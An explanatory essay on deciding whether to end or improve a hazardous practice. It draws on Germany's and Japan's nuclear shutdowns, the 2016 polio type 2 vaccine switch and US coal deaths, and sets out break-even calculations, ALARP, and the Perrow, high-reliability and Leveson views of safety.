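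The published version puts the total at €3–8 billion a year. Twelve billion dollars was worth roughly €11 billion in 2019, so the new range is roughly a quarter to three-quarters of the original estimate. Most of the cost still comes from air pollution, and Jarvis and colleagues still conclude that the closures were worth it only to someone who greatly overestimates the risk or cost of a nuclear accident. But the figure of 1,100 deaths is best treated as an early estimate from a model.

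A second team, in *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, also used hourly generation data and found that the closures led to avoidable carbon emissions. The direction of the result is therefore fairly certain, and most of the doubt is about its size.

The estimate of harm is uncertain partly because it depends on what would have happened without the 2011 decision. Germany already had a law to phase out nuclear power before 2011, and the government had extended the reactors' lives only a few months before Fukushima. Some of the reactors would have closed eventually anyway, so the decision is responsible only for the harm from closing them early. The closures may also have strengthened political support for wind and solar power. If so, a comparison that assumes renewables would have grown just as much without the closures will overstate the harm.

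The harm also depends on when the practice ends. *Nuclear phase-out* describes a model by Knopf and colleagues in which closing all the reactors in 2015, rather than around 2020 or 2022, adds 64 million tons of carbon dioxide. Running them until 2038 would have avoided 45–70 million tons. Germany replaced reactors with coal partly because it chose to close its reactors before its coal plants. The estimate is therefore stronger evidence against that order of closure than against ever giving up nuclear power.

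The estimated harm also depends on which deaths an analyst counts and how the analyst values them. According to the Toulouse School of Economics, the estimate of 1,100 deaths covers only residents of Germany, although smoke crosses borders and some of the replacement power came from plants abroad. Including neighbouring countries would raise the estimate. But air pollution kills mostly older people, so an analyst who values years of life instead of lives would get a lower monetary cost.

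The tail risk is harder to estimate than the harm from pollution, which occurs every year and can be studied in large populations. A reactor accident in a densely populated country might not happen for a century, and Ord and colleagues' argument about flawed analyses applies to any estimate of its chance. Jarvis and colleagues compared a harm that researchers can measure moderately well with one they can hardly measure at all. They may well be right about which is larger, but the air-pollution data are not enough to establish that.

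### Japan's reactors and deaths from cold

Japan also shut down its reactors after Fukushima, and fossil fuels replaced most of their output. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) looked for harm from higher electricity prices rather than from the added air pollution.

The economists argue that replacing nuclear power with fossil fuels raised electricity prices, that higher prices made people use less electricity, and that using less left them less protected in very cold weather, when more of them died. They could compare regions because prices rose by different amounts where reliance on nuclear power had differed. They estimated about 1,280 additional deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 large cities with 28 percent of the country's population. If the rest of the country responded in the same way, the national total would be about 4,600.

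In a short research brief, Neidell and colleagues compare this with the accident's death toll. They cite 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation, or 1,362 altogether. Extrapolated to the whole country, the deaths from higher prices would probably exceed that total within four years. In the 2019 abstract, they conclude that ending nuclear production contributed to more deaths than the accident did. The abstract of the journal version, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (2021), includes the finding about prices and cold but not that comparison.

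Dropping the comparison with the accident's harm was sensible, because the accident had already happened and no decision about the other reactors could undo it. The shutdown should be compared with the accidents those reactors might have had in 2012 or 2013, before anyone had checked whether they could withstand a similar earthquake and tsunami. The first reactor to restart under new safety rules did so in August 2015, so the shutdown was temporary for at least part of the fleet, and the government used the time to learn more about the risk.

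The estimate also assumes that people in small towns and the countryside respond to prices as city residents do. This could make it too high, since rural homes may, for instance, rely more on paraffin heaters. But the study counts only deaths caused by price changes, so any deaths from burning more fossil fuel would add to the total.

Even so, the finding is useful because it points to a harm that a government could have reduced without reopening any reactors, by paying part of poorer or older households' winter electricity bills. The German toll was harder to avoid because reducing it meant burning less coal.

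### Withdrawing a polio vaccine everywhere at once

The 2016 withdrawal of one component of the oral polio vaccine is the most instructive of the three cases, because the people in charge knew in advance that stopping would be dangerous and wrote down conditions for doing it safely. Even so, there were several times as many outbreak cases afterward as before.

Oral polio vaccine, which contains live, weakened virus, is the main reason that paralysis from polio has fallen by more than 99.9 percent since 1988. But the weakened virus is genetically unstable and can regain the ability to paralyse after a few weeks in a single vaccinated child. Where many children lack immunity, it can also pass from child to child until it spreads and paralyses like wild polio.

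The vaccine then in use protected against all three types of polio, but by 2015 its type 2 component was doing more harm than good. Nobody had detected native wild type 2 virus since 1999, yet this component caused more than 90 percent of the cases in vaccine-derived outbreaks, according to *OPV Cessation*, a page from the Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI). The type 2 component also caused up to 38 percent of the paralysis that resulted directly from the vaccine.

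Countries could not safely stop using live type 2 vaccine one at a time. Children born after a country stopped would have had no gut immunity to type 2, while neighbouring countries kept giving a vaccine containing live type 2 virus, which could spread across the border. So in April 2016, 155 countries and territories changed within two weeks to a vaccine with only types 1 and 3. The campaign calls this "the switch".

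Protection against type 2 would instead come from an injected vaccine made of killed virus. This vaccine cannot start an outbreak, and it protects a child from paralysis, but it does much less to stop the virus spreading from one person's gut to another's. Health authorities therefore needed high immunity before the switch and a quick way to stop any outbreak after it. As the final condition for setting a date, WHO (2015) required that no persistent type 2 outbreak had been found anywhere for at least six months.

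In an early assessment for the World Health Organization's polio department, *Study shows “the switch” was a success*, Sutter wrote that the countries had changed over successfully in the largest and fastest vaccine rollout in history. This was true of the two weeks in which the changeover took place.

In their formal evaluation, *Evaluation of the 2016 switch from tOPV to bOPV*, Molodecky and Sutter (2024) called the switch a failure. Type 2 outbreaks had paralysed more than 3,300 children in 43 countries since the switch, compared with 318 in 15 countries from January 2010 to April 2016. GPEI had also spent more than $1.8 billion on responding to outbreaks.

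| Year after the switch | Type 2 outbreak cases | Countries with cases |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 84 | 7 |
| 4 | 544 | 21 |
| 5 | more than 1,000 | 24 |
| 6 | 758 | 20 |
| 7 | 601 | 20 |

### How the outbreaks got away

Most of the problems began before the switch. GPEI went ahead with only 233 million doses of the injected vaccine, about half of what it needed. Planners thought twenty countries were low-risk, so those countries introduced the vaccine late. Another sixteen had introduced it but ran out at times. Angola and Ghana, which had never had a type 2 outbreak, were among the countries that had to wait, and they later had 141 and 33 cases.

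The condition about persistent outbreaks appeared to be largely met, but type 2 virus was already spreading undetected in Somalia, Syria and the Philippines. Type 2 paralyses only about one in 2,000 of the people it infects, so it can spread widely before a doctor sees a case. At that rate, 3,300 cases correspond to more than six million infections.

Rushed preparations also caused harm. The Democratic Republic of the Congo went almost a year without a type 2 vaccination campaign, then held two in March and April 2016, just before the deadline. These campaigns released new vaccine virus into a population with many unprotected children. Outbreaks caused by descendants of that virus appeared about a year later.

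Health workers could fight the outbreaks only with more live type 2 vaccine, the hazard the switch was meant to end. A large, fast campaign immunises enough children to stop the virus, but a small or slow one leaves gaps around its edges where the vaccine virus can start another outbreak. In the Congo, 22 of the 26 separate outbreak strains detected after the switch came from type 2 vaccine used within the country, as did all 14 in Nigeria.

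GPEI had too little vaccine for large campaigns. It had planned a stockpile of 750 million doses but settled for 519 million because it expected outbreaks to become rarer each year. Manufacturers had already stopped making the bulk vaccine because of strict rules on containing the virus. As stocks ran down, GPEI halved the recommended number and size of vaccination rounds. Cases rose more than sixfold from the third year to the fourth, but countries used about 110 million doses in each year.

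Many health officials then delayed their campaigns to wait for a new, more genetically stable type 2 vaccine, which arrived in 2021. It was an improvement, but by May 2024 it had started at least 15 outbreaks, with 94 cases.

Skills had also faded. Nigeria ran fewer preventive campaigns after it eliminated wild polio, and Molodecky and Sutter think this left it less able to respond quickly. Pakistan and Afghanistan still had wild type 1 polio and had kept their teams at work. They stopped their type 2 outbreaks, but it took two years, and the outbreaks paralysed more than 500 children.

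### Whether the decision or its execution failed

Molodecky and Sutter mainly blame execution. They say GPEI and the affected countries could not stop outbreaks, and GPEI's leaders were slow to see how serious the problem had become. Nobody had defined in advance what would count as failure, and there was no formal review in the third year, when one might still have helped.

Egypt's experience supports their view, because the substitute protected children where they received it. More than 95 percent of Egyptian children received routine vaccines, including the injected one. When type 2 virus circulated there between 2020 and 2022, laboratories found it in sewage across the country, but nobody was paralysed. The Congo, where routine coverage was as low as 38 percent, had more than 700 cases.

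The ranking of the causes changed somewhat during the review. An April 2024 draft published for comment (GPEI, 2024) called the switch an "unqualified failure", and the final report dropped the word "unqualified". The draft's annex described stocks of old vaccine as a key to the overall failure, since several countries still held them more than three months after the switch. The final version lists leftover vials as one of ten contributing factors and links them to possibly one or more outbreaks. Neither change affects the case count, but the order of the causes is not settled.

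The total should also be compared with what would have happened without the switch. Outbreak cases rose from about 50 a year before the switch to about 410 a year afterwards, an eightfold increase rather than the tenfold one that the evaluators get by comparing totals. Withdrawing type 2 also prevented some of the paralysis that the vaccine caused directly. The evaluators estimate that all three types together caused 200–400 such cases a year. If type 2 caused 38 percent of them, the switch prevented roughly 600 to 1,200 cases over eight years. Subtracting these from the total, along with the 400 or so outbreak cases expected at the old rate, leaves about 1,700 to 2,300 additional cases of paralysis from the switch.

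Even that estimate assumes outbreaks would have continued at the old rate. The evaluators expected more outbreaks if countries kept using the old vaccine while cutting back their campaigns, so the true harm of ending its use could be lower still. But outbreaks would have had to rise a lot to cancel out that harm.

The planners bear some responsibility for how the switch was carried out, because they knew beforehand that half the injected vaccine was missing and that routine immunisation was weak in the Congo and northern Nigeria. A plan that works only if every country responds quickly and thoroughly has a high substitute risk, which should count in the decision to adopt it. Withdrawing type 2 was probably the right aim, but it was not right to do it in April 2016 with those supplies.

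The planners had also made it hard for GPEI to restore the old vaccine when the outbreaks grew, because production had stopped and containment rules were in force. For the withdrawal of types 1 and 3, Molodecky and Sutter want manufacturers to keep making the oral vaccines, and they want the withdrawal judged a success or failure at the end of the second year. They also suggest considering withdrawal by region, starting with low-risk ones such as Europe and the Americas. Withdrawing by region would lose some of the protection of stopping everywhere at once, but it would give planners a chance to learn before the hardest regions stop. Failure could do more harm this time, since type 1 paralyses about one in 200 of the people it infects.

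### When the substitute is safer

Coal was the harmful substitute in Germany, but in the United States coal itself declined, and natural gas and renewables replaced much of its output.

*Mortality risk from United States coal electricity generation* estimates how many people in Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers Americans aged 65 and over, died from the fine particles that form from coal plants' sulphur dioxide. These particles caused an average of more than 43,000 deaths a year from 1999 to 2007 and about 1,600 in 2020, a fall of 96 percent.

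Ending coal generation accounts for only part of the fall in deaths. American coal plants produced about 60 percent less electricity in 2020 than in 2007, but there would still have been about 17,000 deaths a year if the remaining plants had been as dirty as the old average. The rest of the fall came from closing the dirtiest plants first and from making others safer with equipment that removes sulphur from the smoke.

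Gas has its own dangers, including explosions and leaks of methane, a powerful greenhouse gas. But it contains very little sulphur, so the gas plants that replaced coal probably offset no more than a small part of the gain. This case weakens the use of the German result as a general warning against closing power stations. Whether a closure saves lives or causes deaths depends mainly on how dirty the power station is compared with whatever replaces it.

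### A checklist for estimating substitute risk

Before deciding to end a practice, the people responsible can work through these questions:

1. What will people actually use in the first month, the first year and the tenth year? Planners should base the estimate on the plants, stocks and staff that will exist on each date, not on the substitute they hope to have eventually.
2. How much harm does the substitute do for each unit of service? Multiply this by the amount needed, and check whether the heaviest use will fall on the worst equipment, such as old coal plants.
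3. Who will go without, or pay more? Look for the people least able to cope, and price the help that would protect them as part of the cost of ending.
4. Does the hazard reappear at a supplier, in a neighbouring country or on the road? If so, include it in the total, even though it no longer appears in the organisation's own records.
5. Which skills, stocks and sources of data would disappear? Keep those needed to deal with leftover hazards or to restart the practice, at least until the substitute has proved itself.
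6. What happens if the substitute arrives late, or only half of it arrives? Calculate the harm for that case as well as for the plan, and postpone the ending if the result is unacceptable and a delay is safer.
7. How well does anyone understand the substitute? *Risk-risk tradeoffs* (2016) reports that expert workshops on chemicals suspected of disrupting hormones found the alternatives less studied, and so more uncertain, than the chemicals they would replace. A lack of known harms may only mean that nobody has looked.
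8. What other harms would ending the practice prevent? Count these too, as with the paralysis that the type 2 vaccine caused directly.
9. What would show that the ending is doing more harm than good? Choose the measure, the threshold and the date of the first review beforehand, and name the person who can order a change of course.

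## Choosing: decision rules and a worked calculation

Once the people responsible have estimated what an improvement can achieve and what harm ending the practice would do, they have to compare the two. The simplest method is to express both in money and calculate each option's average yearly cost.

### Comparing the cost of a year

Improving the practice costs C a year in equipment, inspections and staff. If an accident still has a yearly probability q after the improvement and would cause a total loss L, the expected loss from accidents is qL a year. The total expected cost of this option is therefore C + qL a year.

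Ending the practice means giving up V, the yearly value of whatever the substitute fails to provide. It also brings the substitute risk, S, which is the average yearly harm from the substitute or from having none. Ending therefore costs V + S, and it is the better choice when

C + qL > V + S

The break-even probability is the value of q at which the two sides are equal:

q = (V + S − C) / L

Suppose that improving a hazardous plant would cost $50 million a year. Closing it would give up $200 million a year in value and bring a substitute risk of $50 million a year. The worst accident would cost $100 billion, which is equivalent to about 12,700 deaths at the $7.9 million per life that economists used for Germany's reactors. The break-even probability is

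($200m + $50m − $50m) / $100bn = 0.002

or one in 500 a year. If the improved plant is more dangerous than that, the owners should close it. If it is safer, they should keep it and pay for the improvement.

The calculation should also include one-off costs. If dismantling the plant cost $1 billion, spreading that cost over 20 years would add $50 million a year to the cost of ending the practice and raise the break-even probability to one in 400.

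Sometimes C is larger than V + S, which makes ending the practice cheaper even if no accident would ever happen. The Trident D-5 case came close to this, because a redesign would have cost billions of dollars and the new loading procedure was easy to adopt.

### Which input decides the result

Owners usually know C, V and S to within a factor of about two, but they may not know L to within a factor of ten. Changing one input at a time shows how much each affects the result.

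| Input | Range tried | Break-even chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of improving, C | $25m to $100m | one in 444 to one in 667 |
| Value given up, V | $100m to $400m | one in 1,000 to one in 250 |
| Substitute risk, S | $25m to $100m | one in 571 to one in 400 |
| Loss, L | $10bn to $1tn | one in 50 to one in 5,000 |

Doubling or halving any of the first three inputs changes the break-even chance by a factor of two at most. Varying the loss, L, over its range can change it a hundredfold. The chance of an accident, q, may be even more uncertain than the loss. With the other inputs at their original values, ending the practice is better whenever qL is above $200 million a year.

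| Yearly chance, q | L = $10bn | L = $100bn | L = $1tn |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 50 | Even | End | End |
| One in 500 | Improve | Even | End |
| One in 5,000 | Improve | Improve | Even |
| One in 50,000 | Improve | Improve | Improve |

The owners should therefore generally spend their time estimating q and L rather than arguing over whether the plant is worth $200 million or $250 million a year. L is usually easier to estimate because they can count the people and property within reach of an accident.

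The owners cannot determine q from the plant's operating record. By the rule of three, it would take 1,500 years without an accident to show with 95 percent confidence that the chance is below one in 500 a year. They have to rely on engineering analysis instead. In the earlier example, a safeguard was meant to cut a 1 percent yearly chance to one in 100,000. If a reviewer saw a 5 percent chance that the analysis was wrong, improving would still be the better choice. A 20 percent chance of error would raise the overall yearly chance of an accident to almost exactly one in 500, so the decision depends on how far the owners trust the analysis.

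Disagreement between experts has a similar effect. Suppose one reviewer puts the chance at one in 10,000 and another, equally credible, puts it at one in 100. Because the expected loss is proportional to q, the owners should use the ordinary average of the two probabilities, about one in 200, which favours ending the practice. A compromise of one in 1,000 would understate the expected loss and favour improving the practice instead.

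The chance of an accident may also rise with time. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argue that safety defences tend to decay when managers are under pressure to cut costs. Accidents take a while to follow, so the cuts seem harmless and managers make more of them. If a plant's chance of an accident starts at one in 2,000 and doubles every five years, it reaches the break-even point after ten years.

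A partial measure can cost less than either option. Suppose the chance is one in 400, so that improving costs $300 million a year and ending costs $250 million. Running the improved plant half as often would halve the expected loss to $125 million. If the owners drop the least valuable work first, they might lose only a fifth of the plant's value and take on a fifth of the substitute risk, at a combined cost of $50 million. Adding the $50 million for the improvement brings the total to $225 million a year.

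The formula is also useful when the accident rate is easier to estimate than the benefits and harms. After Palomares, at four armed flights a day, SAC could expect a crash about every five to seven and a half years. Leaving aside the cost of any improvement, continuing made sense only if the benefit of a year of flights was at least 13 to 20 percent of the total harm expected from a crash, including clean-up, lost overflight rights and some chance of a nuclear explosion. That would have been hard to argue, because hundreds of missiles were ready in silos.

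### ALARP and gross disproportion

British and Australian regulators require companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), not simply to minimise expected cost. Bunn (2018), in *Guidance on ALARP for Major Hazard Facilities*, explains that a company reaches this level when the time, trouble and cost of reducing the risk further would be unreasonably disproportionate to the reduction.

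Risks fall into three bands. In the top band, the risk is intolerable, so the company must reduce it or stop. In the middle band, the company must show that it has done everything reasonably practicable to reduce the risk. In the bottom band, it need only keep managing the risk well. A risk in the middle band is tolerable, which Bunn distinguishes from acceptable. People put up with a tolerable risk to get a benefit, on the understanding that someone is controlling the risk and will reduce it when possible.

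ALARP can change the answer in two ways. First, it rules out risks in the intolerable band, however valuable the practice is. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) has suggested treating an accident that would kill 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated chance is above one in 5,000 a year. In the worked example, at a chance of one in 1,000, improving the plant has an expected cost of $150 million a year, compared with $250 million for closing it. But if the accident would kill 50 or more people, that chance is above the HSE limit, so the owners would have to find a better improvement or close the plant.

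The other is the test of gross disproportion. *Consequence-Based Decision Making in a Risk-Based Regulated Regime* (Glavan and Palaneeswaran, 2015), a study of explosives manufacture in Australia, explains that a company there must adopt a practicable safety measure unless it can show that the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This test would require a measure that costs slightly more than it saves, whereas an expected-cost test would reject it.

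Closing the plant can count as such a measure. It costs $200 million a year more than improving, before counting accidents, and it saves qL in expected accident losses. If the owners treat three to one as gross disproportion, they should close the plant whenever qL is above about $67 million, which puts the break-even chance at one in 1,500. At ten to one it would be one in 5,000, so choosing the ratio is as important as estimating the loss.

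These methods matter only if someone lists ending the practice as an option. Bunn writes that a company has to consider "fundamentally different options" and cannot just show that its preferred design is about as safe as similar ones. But Glavan and Palaneeswaran report the view that, in practice, people tend to stop reducing risk once it is calculated to be below the limit, and may choose whatever controls reach the target without working down the hierarchy of controls. Two teams may also calculate different risks for the same plant.

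Many companies use a risk matrix, a grid with the severity of an accident on one axis and its likelihood on the other. Bunn finds it of limited value for major hazards, which always end up in the top two levels of severity. For a novel activity with large uncertainties and strong public feeling, he recommends consulting the people affected and having senior managers decide. An engineer following an industry code can settle a routine case.

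### Judging by the worst case

Another kind of rule ignores likelihood. In its pure form, the rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the worked example, the worst outcome of improving is a loss of $100 billion. Unless the substitute could do as much damage, the rule favours ending, even if the chance of an accident were one in a billion. Applied consistently, it would stop almost every activity that could conceivably end in disaster.

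In a milder form, which Glavan and Palaneeswaran call consequence-based assessment, engineers assume that the accident will happen and check whether people would survive it. The 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery shows why this can be better than calculating the risk. Fifteen contractors died in and around temporary trailers, some of which were as close as 121 feet to the drum that released the vapour. A company rule called for 350 feet, but a team at the site had overridden it with its own risk assessment. The team started with the proposed location and then estimated how dangerous it was, although its members did not know how to model a blast.

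The rule would probably have saved lives, because it did not depend on the judgement of people who wanted the trailers nearby. But a worst-case rule can still set too short a distance if it underestimates the worst case, and 350 feet was not safe. Later modelling found that even at 340 feet the blast would have badly deformed a trailer's walls and roof, because a vapour cloud explodes more violently among crowded equipment than in the open.

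Rules for storing military explosives have a firmer basis in trials and past accidents. They set a minimum distance between a store and the nearest occupied building, which grows with the cube root of the quantity, so eight times as much explosive needs twice the distance. Even these rules allow some damage and do not require zero risk.

Worst-case rules are most useful when nobody can estimate the likelihood credibly, or when the people estimating it want a particular answer. They stop being useful when both options have a terrible worst case. In 1961, the worst outcome of flying armed bombers was an accidental nuclear explosion, perhaps on American soil, while the worst outcome of grounding them was a Soviet first strike that succeeded because the bombers were on their runways. A general who looked only at the worst case would have kept them flying.

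Scale aversion, HSE's term for wanting more protection when the possible consequences are large, is a compromise between ignoring likelihood and ignoring scale. One reason for it comes from Perrow, who, according to Ohio University's *Book Review* of *Normal Accidents*, objected that risk assessors count 50 deaths in road accidents across a state the same as 50 deaths in a town of 100 people. The town's survivors have also lost their community. An owner who accepts this argument can multiply L by some factor for the largest accidents. A factor of three lowers the break-even chance to one in 1,500, the same effect as a three-to-one test of disproportion.

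### Keeping options open

Comparing expected costs treats the choice as one to settle now. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed why this can be a mistake when one option is irreversible and better information may arrive later. Their example was the development of a natural area. Preserving the area leaves open the option of developing it later, while development cannot be undone, so preservation has an extra value that a simple comparison of expected benefits leaves out.

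A variation on the worked example shows how large this value can be. Suppose engineers think the improvement is equally likely to work, leaving a yearly chance of one in 10,000, or to fail, leaving one in 200. The average is about one in 390, so ending the practice is better than improving it. But suppose also that a year of laboratory tests would show whether the improvement works.

| Choice | Average cost over ten years |
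|---|---|
| Improve and keep running | $3.05bn |
| End for good | $2.50bn |
| Suspend for a year, test, then choose | $1.65bn |

Suspending the practice costs $250 million in the test year. After that, the plant costs $60 million a year if the improvement works. If it does not, the owners end the practice for good at $250 million a year. Suspending saves about $855 million on average over the ten years compared with ending the practice at once, so the owners could spend up to that much on the tests and on keeping the plant and its staff ready. Running the plant during the tests and then choosing would cost about $55 million more than suspending.

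Irreversibility can count against either choice. An accident that contaminates a city cannot be undone, which is a reason to stop the practice while tests go on. But dismantling a plant or losing its staff may be nearly as permanent, and that favours suspending the practice over ending it. Type 2 polio vaccine, for example, was hard to bring back after it was withdrawn.

Waiting has value only if someone can learn something in the meantime that could change the decision. Otherwise, a suspension just delays the decision. Engineers can test a valve or a shutdown system while a plant is idle, but suspending SAC's flights could not have shown whether a cabin fire or a refuelling error would cause the next crash.

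### Perrow's case for abandoning some technologies

After an accident, people may disagree about q by a factor of a hundred, with no test that could settle it soon. The outcome then depends on whether the practice must stop unless someone shows that it is safe, or may continue unless someone shows that it is not. Safety researchers have argued about which rule to use since the 1980s.

Perrow holds that some systems will have accidents whatever their operators do. A system is interactively complex if separate failures can combine in ways that nobody foresaw. It is tightly coupled if trouble spreads from one part to the next before anyone can work out what is happening. His model was the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a power reactor in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and coolant escaped for 140 minutes, but the light on the control panel showed only that the valve had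 received a signal to close. According to Ohio University, the valve failure and three others happened within 13 seconds, and the operators could not reasonably have known about any of them.

He also thought that operators of such systems face contradictory demands. They must follow central instructions, because improvising in one part may cause trouble in another, but they must also improvise, because the instructions cannot cover a combination of failures that nobody has imagined.

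From this he drew a chart with catastrophic potential on one axis and the cost of alternatives on the other, and divided it into three regions:

- Abandon the technologies with high catastrophic potential and cheap alternatives. He put nuclear power and nuclear weapons here.
- Restrict those that are somewhat less dangerous or harder to replace, such as some marine transport and DNA research.
- Tolerate and improve the rest, including chemical plants, air traffic control, mining and road traffic.

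Perrow summed up the message for the worst of them as "abandon this, it is beyond your capabilities".

The chart is close to the break-even formula, with catastrophic potential corresponding roughly to qL and the cost of alternatives to V + S. The main difference is that Perrow expects little from spending on improvement, because added safeguards make a complex system more complex. One of his examples is the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, where part of the core melted in 1966 after a piece of zirconium, installed as an extra safety feature, broke off and blocked the coolant. After Fukushima, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists repeated the conclusion that some complex systems are "just too dangerous to exist".

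Two of his placements look doubtful in hindsight. He put chemical plants among the systems to tolerate in the year of the Bhopal leak, which killed more people than he seems to have expected of the industry, but the large cuts in chemical stocks afterwards suggest that he was right to advise improving the plants. He also treated nuclear power as easy to replace. The deaths that economists have linked to the German and Japanese shutdowns suggest that replacing it does more harm than he thought, at least when coal is the alternative.

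### The high-reliability reply

In the late 1980s and early 1990s, a group of American researchers, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, argued that some organisations run dangerous systems for decades with very few accidents. They studied two aircraft carriers, air traffic control, electricity grids and fire-fighting teams.

*High reliability organizations* (2019), an account of the theory, lists the features this research singled out in such organizations. Their leaders put safety first and say so consistently. Several independent channels can carry out each vital task, and people close to a danger have the authority to act on it. Staff train continuously, imagine possible failures and learn from near misses. On this view, the default should be to keep the practice and run it better.

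The weak point is the evidence that an organisation is highly reliable. Dulac and colleagues quote Roberts's test, under which an organisation qualifies if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. SAC flew about 22,000 armed sorties without a nuclear explosion, so it would have passed if only an explosion counts as a catastrophe. Yet it lost two or three of those bombers and spread plutonium in two countries. By the rule of three, 10,000 operations without a catastrophe show only that the catastrophe rate is probably below three in 10,000. At twelve operations a day, that would still allow more than one catastrophe a year.

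Dulac and colleagues also argue that the researchers had picked easy cases. Air traffic control is safe because its designers divided the sky into sectors and kept aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. In peacetime, a carrier can delay or divert its aircraft. Even the most junior sailor on deck may stop a landing, but that is a simple decision that favors safety. The space shuttle was a harder case, with just over 4,000 parts whose failure could destroy it. NASA had issued more than 3,000 waivers that let it fly with unresolved problems in those parts.

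### Leveson's case for design

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT and one of Dulac's co-authors, rejects both starting points. She thinks Perrow was right that complexity and tight coupling are dangerous but wrong to treat them as fixed properties of an industry, because engineers choose how complex and tightly coupled a design is. They can often make a system safer by simplifying it, which Perrow's argument about added safeguards does not cover.

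She also distinguishes safety from reliability. A part is reliable if it does what its designers specified, but a system can kill people even when all its parts are reliable. The Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft, probably crashed because its software took a stray signal from the unfolding legs as a sign of landing and shut off the engines. Both the legs and the software worked as specified. Better-trained or more vigilant staff would not have prevented this unless someone had examined how the legs and the software interacted.

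In *Safety-III*, Leveson (2026) applies the argument to hospitals. She puts eliminating a hazard first, making it rarer second, and limiting the harm third. For example, a nurse may connect a feeding tube to a line meant for medicine or oxygen. Policies and training make this mistake less common, but connectors of different shapes make it impossible. They cost more than universal connectors, though Leveson notes that the accidents that still happen with universal ones may cost more in the long run.

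The connectors remove a hazard without ending a practice, since patients still receive food and medicine through tubes. Many of her best examples do the same, and they are a strong reason to look for a design change before choosing between ending the practice and writing new rules for it. They are less helpful when the hazard is the purpose of the system, as with a nuclear weapon.

Her order of priority also lets engineers move on from elimination when it is impossible or when "the tradeoffs are unacceptable". She gives no general test for when tradeoffs are unacceptable, and she is sceptical of calculated probabilities in complex systems. She does recognise that in medicine, leaving a patient untreated may be more dangerous than a risky treatment. But someone deciding whether to close a plant still has to compare the losses from closing it with those from keeping it open, and without probabilities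 they must rely on judgement.

### What each view predicts

Perrow's theory seems to predict that complex, tightly coupled industries will have more accidents than others. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues checked this against his own classification. Aircraft and nuclear weapons are in his most dangerous category, but airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident. Manufacturing and mining rank much lower, yet refineries, chemical plants and mines have had many accidents. Perrow admitted that he might have judged some systems simple because they had few accidents, which would make the argument circular.

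The comparison is not entirely fair to Perrow. His theory is about unforeseen interactions between failures, so it does not cover a miner killed by falling rock. The record of nuclear weapons is also weak evidence of safety, because a single switch prevented an explosion at Goldsboro. Leveson and colleagues accept that people can read such near misses as proof of either luck or good defences.

The larger problem is that accidents can be "normal" in Perrow's sense and still be very rare. Perrow, as quoted by Ohio University, compares them with death, which is normal although each person dies only once. One accident every ten years and one every 100,000 years would both fit the theory, but they lead to opposite decisions if the break-even chance is one in 500. His more useful prediction is that accidents will keep happening for new reasons after engineers fix the old ones. The five crashes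 on airborne alert fit this prediction well.

High-reliability theory predicts that the same technology will be safe in one organisation and dangerous in another. The polio switch gives this some support, since the outcome was far better in Egypt than in the Congo. Leveson (2026), however, writes that industrial organisations which followed high-reliability principles "religiously" have had some of the worst accidents of the past 30 years, and cites the Texas City explosion and the Deepwater Horizon oil-rig disaster of 2010.

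Texas City is a poor example for her because the organisation was not preoccupied with failure, though its managers may have talked about high reliability. Glavan and Palaneeswaran report that critical alarms did not work, operators did not follow the start-up procedure, and the company never replaced a venting system it should have replaced for safety reasons. An audit after the explosion found more than 300 violations of federal safety standards. The case shows that professing the principles is not enough, which is a reason to discount any improvement that consists mainly of a promise to change the culture.

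If Leveson is right, changing a design will reduce harm even if the people stay much the same. Los Alamos is a good test of this, because remote operation protected the staff when Lady Godiva produced its burst. She also cites aviation, where accident rates have fallen dramatically. Aviation is weaker evidence, because airlines changed their training and reporting as well as their aircraft, and high-reliability researchers claim air traffic control as a success for their own view.

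Of the three, Leveson's approach is the best guide to which improvements to try, and Perrow's is a useful warning when each accident has a new cause. None of them provides the probability that the decision needs, so the default should depend on the stakes rather than be the same for every practice. If an accident would be irreversible and a tolerable substitute exists, those who want to continue should have to show that the chance of an accident is below the break-even point. If ending the practice would do serious harm, those who want to stop should have to show that the substitute can safely replace it.

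### Criteria for the choice

The first two lines in this table determine the choice in most cases because they set the expected loss. The other lines matter most when that loss is within about a factor of ten of the break-even point, or when nobody can estimate it.

| Question | Speaks for ending | Speaks for improving | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is an accident after the improvement? | Above break-even once doubts about the analysis are included | Well below break-even, even with those doubts | Independent review of the analysis, and a check of predicted against actual minor failures |
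| How large is the possible loss? | Many deaths among bystanders, or damage that cannot be undone | Limited damage that the owner can repair and pay for | A model of the worst credible accident at the actual site |
| Why do accidents happen? | A different cause each time | One known cause that a design change removes | Causes of past accidents and near misses |
| What kind of improvement is it? | Mostly rules, training and promises | A physical change that works without anyone's attention | Each change sorted by its level in the hierarchy of controls |
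| Is the practice still needed? | Something else already serves the purpose | Nothing else can serve it in time | A trial of the substitute at full demand |
| How dangerous is the substitute? | Safer, and well understood | As dangerous, or little studied | Harm per unit of service, including harm to other people and places |
| Can the choice be reversed? | The practice could restart if the need returned | Ending would destroy skills or equipment that are hard to rebuild | Time and cost of a restart |
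| Could tests settle the matter soon? | Yes, and they can run during a suspension | Only if the practice continues, and at low risk | A test plan with a date and a result that would change the decision |
| Who bears the risk? | People who gain little and never agreed to it | People who benefit and know the danger | A comparison of who is exposed with who benefits |

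## Carrying out an ending and keeping it ended

The people who decide to end a practice must also decide whether to stop at once or in stages, whether to stop permanently or only until a condition is met, who may order a restart, and what evidence that person needs. If they leave these questions open, the staff who ran the practice will probably answer them, and those staff may want to resume it.

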